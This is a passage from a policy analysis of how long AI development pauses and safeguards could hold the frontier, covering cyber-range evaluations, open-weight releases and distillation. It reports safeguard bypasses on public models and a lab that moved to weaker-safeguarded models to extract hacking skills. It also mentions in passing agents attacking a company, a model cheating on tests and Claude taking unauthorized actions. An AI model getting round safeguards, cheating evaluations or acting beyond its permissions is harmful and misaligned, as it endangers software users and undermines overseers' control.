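*All five large US developers*, with Meta and xAI. Moonshot is still the nearest outsider, and the answer is again 4.4 months.

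*Those five with Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu.* The nearest outsider with a score is now Thinking Machines, a US start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, whose best model scored 150.17.
162.48 − 150.17 = 12.31 points
12.31 / 14 = 0.879 years, or 10.6 months

The 4.4-month gap could be as small as 2.4 months or as large as 6.6 if Kimi K3's true score is anywhere in its 90% interval and Fable 5's is exact. Using Moonshot's own pace of 16.8 points over the past year, instead of the common pace of 14, gives a gap of 3.7 months.

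The same exercise can start a year earlier, since the releases that followed are now known. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150. Each coalition would have kept the top score at 150 until a developer outside it released a higher-scoring model, assuming outsiders progressed as they actually did.

| Coalition | Halt in August 2025: actual time until an outsider passed | Halt in August 2026: estimate |
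|---|---|---|
| The leader alone (OpenAI in 2025, Anthropic in 2026) | 3.4 months (Google) | 0.7 months (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 3.4 months (Google) | 4.4 months (Moonshot) |
| Those two and Google | 6.4 months (xAI) | 4.4 months (Moonshot) |
| Those three, Meta and xAI | 8.0 months (Zhipu) | 4.4 months (Moonshot) |
| Those five and four Chinese developers | 11.2 months (Thinking Machines) | 10.6 months (Thinking Machines) |

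Including Google, Meta and xAI would have more than doubled the length of the halt in 2025, but it adds nothing in 2026 because Moonshot's best model was level with Google's. But the 2025 column suggests that 4.4 months is too short. The best Chinese model in August 2025 was 5.2 points behind GPT-5, almost exactly as far as Kimi K3 was behind Fable 5 a year later. At 14 points a year, Chinese developers should have caught up in four and a half months, but they took eight. An all-American halt might therefore last four to eight months.

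Converting a gap in points into months can also overstate a lead. When o1 came out in December 2024, Google was 7.5 points behind, a gap that should have taken more than six months to close, but Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 after three and a half months. o1 was one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and other developers caught up quickly once they had learned to do the same. A coalition that halts just after a new method appears should expect its lead to shrink faster than usual.

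### Six weeks, 90 days and a year or two

Anthropic has postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, but in August it led OpenAI by only 20 days. If Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks while OpenAI continued, OpenAI would have caught up in less than three weeks. A leader acting alone therefore could not hold the frontier for even six weeks, but OpenAI and Anthropic together could, with about three months to spare.

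The coalition could also have sustained a halt for 90 days, though with a smaller margin. Ninety days is the longest wait under Amodei's proposed speed limit. Such a wait would slow a developer much less than a halt of the same length, so a coalition that could sustain the halt should also be able to sustain the wait.

The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would be much harder to get. Even the nine developers in the last row are less than a year ahead of the nearest outsider. A one-year halt would also need Thinking Machines, for a total of ten, and the nearest outsider would then be the Chinese developer MiniMax, 12.6 months behind. A two-year halt would also need MiniMax, Nvidia and Mistral, for a total of 13. The true numbers are probably higher, because Xiaomi and other developers have no score in Epoch's table, and in two years companies that don't exist yet could catch up.

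The US companies could halt for a year before outsiders caught up if outsiders improved much more slowly than 14 points a year. For Moonshot to take that long to close its gap, it would have to slow to about 5 points a year, less than a third of its recent pace. Whether a halt by the leaders would slow outsiders that much depends on how much the outsiders' progress relies on American models and chips.

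### Why the true gaps may be different

Independent evaluators can test only the models a company lets them use. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that none could evaluate Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic did not release it publicly. The score for Fable 5 also partly reflects an older, weaker model, which may answer when Fable's safeguards flag a prompt. This happened on about 8% of the tasks when Artificial Analysis ran its index. A restraint on training would apply to companies' internal models. If the leaders had a hidden model 3 points better than their best public one, their real lead would be two and a half months longer than the table shows. Outsiders may have unreleased models too, but the leaders have lately had more reason to withhold theirs.

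Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. If they do, the published gap is too small. Partly to prevent such tuning, version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index for the first time puts 60% of its weight on private questions or hidden answers. In that version, the gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open although its weights were not yet out. On a set of very hard exam questions, Kimi scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%.

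Tuning may not explain the whole increase, because the new version also gives much more weight to long practical tasks, and the Chinese models may simply be worse at those. But one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28% to Google's Gemini 4 Argon's 25.7% on one of the new coding tests, in which the maintainers of real software projects judge whether they would accept a model's changes.

Gaps differ by skill even among the leaders. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on a test of command-line work, the highest of any model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reproduces Anthropic's own November figures, in which Gemini 4 Carbon came first at automating business processes but last of the three leading developers' models at software engineering. Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science in Raschka's breakdown.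 A general index can therefore greatly overstate or understate a developer's gap in any one dangerous skill.

A model's score also depends on how much the tester spends. Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points on the Artificial Analysis index between its lowest and highest effort settings, almost twice the gap between Anthropic and Moonshot, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. An outsider with a somewhat weaker model could make up part of its gap by spending more on each task, at least for a few tasks it cared about.

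Ordinary users would hardly notice some of these gaps. Gemini 4 Argon led Arena's October vote with a rating of 1525, and Kimi K3 had 1488. Under the usual Elo formula, that 37-point gap means voters would prefer Gemini's answer about 55% of the time. No OpenAI model made the overall top ten. Arena measures voters' preferences, which are a bad guide to whether a model can do AI research but a better guide to whether customers would leave a developer that held back.

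Some people think the leading developers are much further ahead than the scores indicate. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued in September that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier, that the others will find it hard to catch up, and that China is too far behind to threaten the US lead. He cites AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, along with revenues and benchmark scores. David Sacks's claim that the two companies have a duopoly assumes a similar lead. If this view is right, an agreement with only these two members could hold the frontier for longer than 4.4 months.

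OpenAI and Anthropic were clearly ahead in the August scores, and the mathematical results may well reflect abilities that general benchmarks no longer capture. But Google's recovery is evidence against a lasting duopoly. Google was about four and a half months behind in August, and by November it was competing for first place while both leaders were still releasing new models. If Google is now level with them, a pact between OpenAI and Anthropic alone might last only weeks.

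## Who must join for safeguards to work

Developers well behind the frontier also matter for safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that one of its models was too good at hacking for general release. Less than five months later, a Chinese developer published the weights of a model that did nearly as well on one of the hacking tests Anthropic ran. This gap gives some idea of how long one developer's caution stays effective, and how much that depends on what other developers do.

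### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had no plans to make it generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic's rival Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model.

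Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It also said that general release would need much stronger safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet built and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas, and kept Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Later versions are paired in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and both biologists and security teams must pass vetting to use the Mythos version.

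### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack, from first exploring a company's network to taking full control of it, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which has about 20 machines, and can use up to 100 million tokens. The network is an easy target by real-world standards because AISI planted a route for the attack, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

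In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole chain, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the chain in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 in April came from an early version, and that the Glasswing partners had the stronger one. The April score is therefore not good evidence that GPT-5.5 had caught up with the model Anthropic was withholding. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Ten runs per model on AISI's range are too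 few to establish whether one model was better. If both had the same true success rate, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would still occur by chance more than a third of the time.

### How long the ability stayed scarce

By late July, four publicly released closed models had solved the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved it in 1 of 10 attempts. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later did.

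Kimi still fell well short of Mythos Preview. It averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's result. In another test, on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running the attacker's own code. The best US models did so on about half of the 41 tasks.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closer. Zhipu announced the model on 14 August and held back its weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that GLM-5.3 lacked meaningful safeguards. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in Anthropic's runs of the Chrome test, GLM-5.3 built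 a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

| Date in 2026 | Days since 7 April | Model | Who could use it | Attempts that finished The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | 6 of 10 |
| 23 April | 16 | GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 3 of 10 |
| 9 June | 63 | Claude Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards | – |
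| 23 July at the latest | 107 | The two best public closed models | The public, with safeguards | 6 and 7 of 10 |
| 27 July (planned) | 111 | Kimi K3 | Anyone, from the weights | 1 of 10 |
| About 28 August | 143 | GLM-5.3 | Anyone, from the weights | – |

Anthropic's restriction alone therefore kept the ability scarce for between 16 days and three and a half months. The low figure applies if GPT-5.5 counts as comparable, and the high one if the count runs until public models did as well on the range as the partners' version. After that, safeguards on the public models kept the ability from most attackers. If GLM-5.3 ended the scarcity, it lasted 143 days (4.7 months) in total, and safeguards at OpenAI and elsewhere account for 36 to 127 of those days.

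That assumes the safeguards on public models worked, but some were weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose ways to bypass the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The 143 days also apply to only one skill, turning a known flaw into a working attack. The ability to find flaws may never have been scarce. AISLE, a start-up mentioned by Epoch, claims that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June two security companies found Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, on a par with the leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws.

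The ability to carry out long attacks with many dependent stages may have stayed scarce for longer than 143 days. The testing company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen such scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By that measure, GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind the closed models and had probably not caught up with Mythos Preview.

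Still, 4.7 months seems a fair central figure, and is shorter than Anthropic expected. In June it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, but the first model without safeguards took less than three months.

### Why an open-weight release is different

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, fix safeguards that fail and, as a last resort, switch the model off. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. People can then copy the model, share it, run it on private machines where nobody can monitor them, and remove the safeguards the developer trained into it.

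An open-weight developer has to join an agreement before it publishes a model above the danger threshold. A company with a badly protected closed model can still fix that model after joining. If Zhipu had joined in October, GLM-5.3 would have remained as available as before, and the agreement could have covered only Zhipu's later models. The two weeks Zhipu took for safety work in August were the last time anyone's rules could have affected GLM-5.3.

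It also means that an agreement made now can't make dangerous capabilities as scarce as they were in April. The least protected dangerous model is at least as capable as GLM-5.3, and that will remain true. New safeguards can now protect only the capabilities above that level.

Open release helps defenders, especially those not on any developer's access list. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web. AISI also values being able to run a model without sending data to its developer. But these benefits don't restore control over a model after its release.

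### The weakest-provider argument

Lawfare presents the argument that progress in open models makes a restriction by any one developer moot. One of its examples is Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, which came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and was competitive with it on structured security tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting flaws. The most extreme form of the argument, that one developer without safeguards defeats everyone else's, depends on five premises.

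1. Above some level of ability, an unprotected model is a real help to people who want to do harm.
2. At least one developer offers a model above that level without working safeguards.
3. People who want to misuse AI can find that model, afford it and get it running.
4. It serves their purpose about as well as the protected models would.
5. Their targets are as vulnerable as they were before the unprotected model came out.

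If all five are true, anyone whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away goes to the unprotected model and does the same damage. All the other developers' safeguards then prevent no damage and only inconvenience honest customers.

For hacking, GLM-5.3 is strong evidence that an unprotected model exists that could help an attacker. Price is no barrier either. AISI estimates that one full attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It is doubtful whether misusers switch to the unprotected model, whether it is good enough for them, and whether the targets stay as they were.

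### Do misusers switch?

Some attackers won't switch to an unprotected model when a protected one refuses to help. People use the tools they know, and someone who gets a refusal may give up. Suppose that ten people would use a protected model for an attack if it let them, and that six of them switch to an unprotected one when it refuses. The safeguards still stop four attacks. But the six are likely to include the professional criminals and intelligence agencies, who have the most patience and do the most damage, so the safeguards probably prevent well below 40% of the harm.

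There is little direct evidence on how many switch. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls writing in early October that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month when he wrote that, and he had seen little sign of harm. "Black October", a run of critical flaws in widely used software, followed, along with a security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. By the end of the month, he still largely held his view but was nervous about it.

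Neither a lack of visible attacks nor a surge in disclosed flaws is very informative about GLM-5.3's effect. Attackers need time to build on a new tool, and they don't publish their results. A surge in disclosed flaws may even be good news, because it often means that defenders found them first. Epoch found that serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, months before GLM-5.3 existed.

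### Is the unprotected model good enough?

Which developers must join depends on the target. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder cyber range, with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Those two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

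AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. In public use, those safeguards restrict attackers' access to this ability, and open-weight models seem unlikely to offer it yet. So safeguards at the few leading developers still help protect well-defended targets, even without Zhipu's participation.

The result came from a small network where no person or AI was responding to the intrusion, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that it doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it does show how much better the newest model can be than its recent predecessors, and that gap is why the leaders' safeguards are worth having.

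How long safeguards remain useful depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. If these models keep to the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured, they will reach the level of GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. An attacker targeting a badly run hospital or a small business doesn't need GPT-6 Astra, and a model that can handle something like The Last Ones may be enough.

### What defenders can do with a few months

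This is the best reply to the argument because it starts from the premise that the ability will spread and concerns what happens first. By June, the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug* reports that Mozilla used it to make 14 months' worth of security fixes to Firefox in 30 days. The article argues that the dangerous case is the one where attackers get such a model before the people who maintain the software do.

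Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them. The median wait between writing a fix and releasing it was 19 days for the Firefox fixes examined in Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, and corporate software typically takes many weeks or months. Mozilla could go through that cycle seven times in 143 days, while a company that needs five months to install an update would not have finished once. That company may even be worse off in the meantime, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw.

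Mozilla did not fix every vulnerability in Firefox, even with months of help from a model at least as strong as GLM-5.3. Firefox was among the best-prepared pieces of software in the world. Yet Lambert recounts that after GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, came out, Epoch AI used it to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened the page in Firefox. An attacker would still have had to lure people to the page.

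Restricting a model also keeps it from most defenders. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the strongest hacking models and tools to protect themselves. By June about 200 organisations had access. Wider access helps defenders fix security flaws faster, but it also gives more people a chance to misuse the model or let it leak. The developer therefore has to decide how widely to share the model while it still has a head start.

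On balance the head start was useful, and a second developer with good safeguards made it longer. For hacking, a coalition can therefore be worth having even if it is incomplete and everyone knows it will fail in a few months, provided that defenders use the time to make repairs. It most needs the developers that would otherwise release the ability first, which were Anthropic and OpenAI in April and Zhipu by August.

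### Biological misuse

Biology is harder because defenders can do much less in a few months. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every customer, but nobody can patch the human immune system. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects that serious biological risks may soon follow the cyber ones, and notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through US or European regulation. That is roughly 18 to 20 times the 143 days for which the ability to exploit software flaws stayed scarce in 2026. Regulators can move much faster in an emergency, and some defences, such as spotting outbreaks early, don't depend on a new drug, but 143 days would still be too short to do much.

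Biology is an easier case than hacking because a hacking model can carry out most of an attack itself, whereas a biological weapon requires materials and skilled laboratory work. AISI finds that frontier models now far exceed PhD-level experts on its biology questions, but stresses that this knowledge falls far short of the help a researcher gives at the bench. An unprotected model might therefore be useless to most people who want to misuse it. This weakens the premise that misusers can turn to such a model and do the same damage, at least until models get better at guiding practical work.

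But a single success could kill a very large number of people, and the harm may be impossible to repair. Safeguards already look uneven. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models used for comparison. This suggests that if a later model could help someone make a weapon, its developer might not have the necessary safeguards in place, though it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 itself could give such help.

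A coalition against biological misuse would therefore have to last for years, while one against hacking can do some good in months. If models well below the frontier can be dangerous in biology, the biological coalition would also need more members than the roughly 13 required for a two-year halt, and every developer that publishes model weights would have to join before its first dangerous release.

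## Whether outsiders keep their pace when the leaders slow down

A halt by all five large US developers in August 2026 would have held the frontier in place for 4.4 months if Moonshot had kept gaining 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But Moonshot made its recent gains while the leaders were also advancing, and their progress probably contributed to its speed. Followers train on the leaders' outputs, read their papers, hire their staff and learn from their releases what is possible. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a halt cut off this help, it would hold the frontier in place for longer than the measured lag suggests.

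### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The follower sends the teacher many prompts, saves the responses, and trains its own model to predict them token by token. In terms of the measure Pachocki proposed, this lowers the student's log-perplexity on text the teacher wrote.

The method saves the most on tasks where the student rarely succeeds. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its successful attempts. If it solves a certain kind of programming problem once in 1,000 tries, its developer pays for about 1,000 tries to get one success. A teacher that solves the problem half the time needs only about two tries.

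Followers especially want the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because it contains the steps as well as the result. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, to use the grades as the score in reinforcement learning.

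Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, which is uncontroversial. The dispute is about companies that covertly distil someone else's model.

### The allegations against Chinese developers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of getting round this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which generated more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its response). In June it wrote to the US Senate about Alibaba, and Reuters, which saw the letter, reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger numbers.

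| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages are only roughly comparable because Anthropic counted over different periods. DeepSeek's 14 days in July contained about 80 times as many exchanges as the whole campaign Anthropic had reported in February. Not all of these exchanges became training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. It also alleges that Moonshot showed customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's and kept at least some of them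 for training.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA released a joint advisory that accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) of distilling US models on an industrial scale. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

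One of their claims, reported by Caixin Global (2026), is that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3, the model that put Moonshot only 4.4 months behind. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. Moonshot could have used such data in the last stages of training, but could hardly have used it to pretrain a model of that size. Anthropic's own September report mentions only one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The other campaigns it describes targeted older Opus models.

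China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the allegations had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a normal industry practice and accused the US of double standards because, it said, US companies distil Chinese models too (translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). At least one has done so. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published that model's weights, whereas Anthropic tries to stop Chinese developers from using Claude.

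The ministry had taken a similar line in July, when it denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models but argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the September reply addressed none of the allegations against particular companies. The six companies did not respond to requests for comment.

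Anthropic relies on network addresses and data attached to the requests to attribute the campaigns, and outsiders can't examine either. It says other companies corroborated some of the February findings. The claim that Chinese developers used Claude on a large scale seems fairly well supported, but how much their models gained is far less clear. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial" but said the company could not quantify them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

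In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert thinks the benefits of distillation are very uneven. A follower that doesn't yet have its own training process for a skill can gain enormously from a little of the leader's data. But most distillation, he writes, is the more routine work of processing and refining existing data, which many models can do. If he is right, losing access to Claude would slow Moonshot a lot in a few areas and not much in the rest.

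### Who would have to cut off the supply

Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. So withholding a model seems to stop others from distilling it. Release delays can lengthen a developer's lead by keeping followers from training on the withheld model's outputs, although ChinaTalk does not count such delays as pacing.

Followers can react quickly to a release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This exposes a gap in Amodei's proposed speed limit. If an American developer sold a new model during its 60-to-90-day wait, a developer outside US law could use it from the first day to help build its own models. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba has already used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and reinforcement learning tasks.

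Protection against distillation is another weakest-link good. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, but gave up because of Anthropic's safeguards. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. To stop Zhipu from distilling models better than its own, a coalition would have to include every company that sells access to one, and members would have to protect their older models as well as their newest.

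The members may not agree on how far to go. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta and Microsoft, that called distillation an essential technique and urged policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised extraction. The US agencies suggested that developers subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

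Developers can defend themselves better against distillation. By October, Anthropic claimed that its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). That figure covers only Anthropic's platform, and Zhipu has already shown that it will go elsewhere.

### Papers, people and proof

During a halt, followers would still be working through the papers the leaders had already published, even if members agreed to publish nothing further on the capabilities they are restraining, as Alaga and Schuett propose.

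Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them that never appears in papers, such as which promising ideas failed. A halt might even spread more of this knowledge, if people who want to keep building join an outsider or found their own company. Amodei describes hiring as a way for good safety practices to spread, because companies become interested in a practice when recruits who turned them down say it was why they chose Anthropic. Training methods presumably spread through hiring too.

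Followers also benefit from knowing that something works, since they can stop spending money on approaches that may lead nowhere. OpenAI showed in September 2024, with a preview of o1, that a model trained to reason at length could do much better, and by the following March Google had a model that surpassed the full version of o1. Google may have been well on its way already, so it's unclear how much the demonstration helped. Even disclosures meant for safety can have this effect. Rivals can learn from Pachocki's perplexity figures roughly how well OpenAI's models could predict code when those models began to settle open mathematical problems, although they can't compare their own scores exactly.

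All of these channels would stay open for some time after a halt. The leaders' best public models would still be on sale, at or near the ceiling, and outsiders could keep learning from them. This help should shrink as an outsider catches up, because a developer can learn little from models only slightly better than its own.

### Catching up and going first

How cheaply can a follower match a known result? Researchers estimate how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of capability falls as methods improve. Ho and colleagues' estimate that it halves every 8 months amounts to dividing it by about 3 each year. Epoch AI has an estimate of about 6, and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, arrived at 16 to 60. If the leader reached the level with R times as much computing power as the outsider has, and the requirement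 falls by a factor of f each year, then

years until the outsider can match it = ln R / ln f

| Estimate | Yearly factor f | Outsider with a tenth of the leader's computing power | Outsider with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 27 months | 53 months |
| Epoch AI | 6 | 15 months | 31 months |
| MIRI researcher, low end | 16 | 10 months | 20 months |
| MIRI researcher, high end | 60 | 7 months | 13 months |

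The answer varies fourfold depending on which estimate is used. Part of the spread may come from distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs. That model needs less computing power of its own, so an estimate based on followers' models can overstate how much methods have improved.

Even an accurate figure for catching up would probably not apply beyond the frontier, because it measures how much less computing power a result takes once someone has achieved it. Beyond the frontier, a developer has no stronger model to copy, nobody has shown which methods work, and it must use its own computing power on experiments that fail. If the high estimates did apply there, an outsider with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match the leader in 7 to 10 months and have the equivalent of ten times the leader's computing power after another 7 to 10 months. That seems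 implausible for a company that has relied heavily on copying.

So a halt could keep slowing progress even after an outsider catches up. Suppose Moonshot reached the ceiling after five months, but then advanced at only a third of the leaders' old speed. The restraint would have ended by the definition used so far, but the frontier would still be moving much more slowly than before the halt. thezvi thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei allows, and doubts in particular that China would push the frontier very far.

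From 2023 to 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and never led. That fits this view, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Chinese developers were as fast as the Americans and had started from behind. Only a halt or a long slowdown by the leaders could show which is right.

### Chips

Distillation can reduce the computing power an outsider needs for reinforcement learning, but the outsider still has to pretrain a large model and run it for users. If Pachocki is right that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, a chip shortage would hold an outsider back more as it approached the ceiling, since good answers from a teacher model can't make up for a weak base model. Anthropic says large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, though it campaigns for export controls and so has an interest in that conclusion.

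The extent of Moonshot's chip shortage is disputed. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said in July that the company appeared to have obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules bar it from buying, and to have used more of them in Thailand (PC Watch, *好調の中国AI「Kimi K3」に米政府が待った、Fable蒸留の疑い*, 2026). If he is right, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence of what a developer can do with few chips.

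An outsider's computing power also grows. An outsider that starts with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs 27 months to reach the leader's level at Ho and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress, but only 16 if it also doubles its computing power every year. A halt also helps it, because the computing power needed to match the leaders stops rising.

### What happened when the leaders paused

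OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work in 2026, and rivals released new models around the same time.

| Restraint | What the developer held back | Rivals' releases around that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Muse Spark 1.2 (5 August), Muse Glimmer (10 August), Grok 4.6 (12 August), Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro (13 August), GLM-5.3 (announced 14 August) |
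| OpenAI, September | Work on its most capable models, then the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, all available for testing by the end of October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, until January at the earliest | Three Gemini 4 models, Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Astra, all in November |

Google is the most striking case, as it went from about four and a half months behind in August to competing for first place in November. This doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI stood still while Google gained.

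The dates don't support that. Every release in the first row came before Kahn (2026) reported OpenAI's account of its August pause on the 18th, so none of them can have been a response to the announcement. Developers also train a model for months before releasing it, so Google must have begun work on the Gemini 4 models well before OpenAI's September pause, and would probably have released something like them anyway. Nobody outside Google knows whether it brought a release date forward or changed a training run because a rival had paused.

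The pauses were also too small to test whether followers depend on leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling their existing models throughout, so distillers still had models to learn from. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic also paused some training over the summer and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) stresses that neither company was stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

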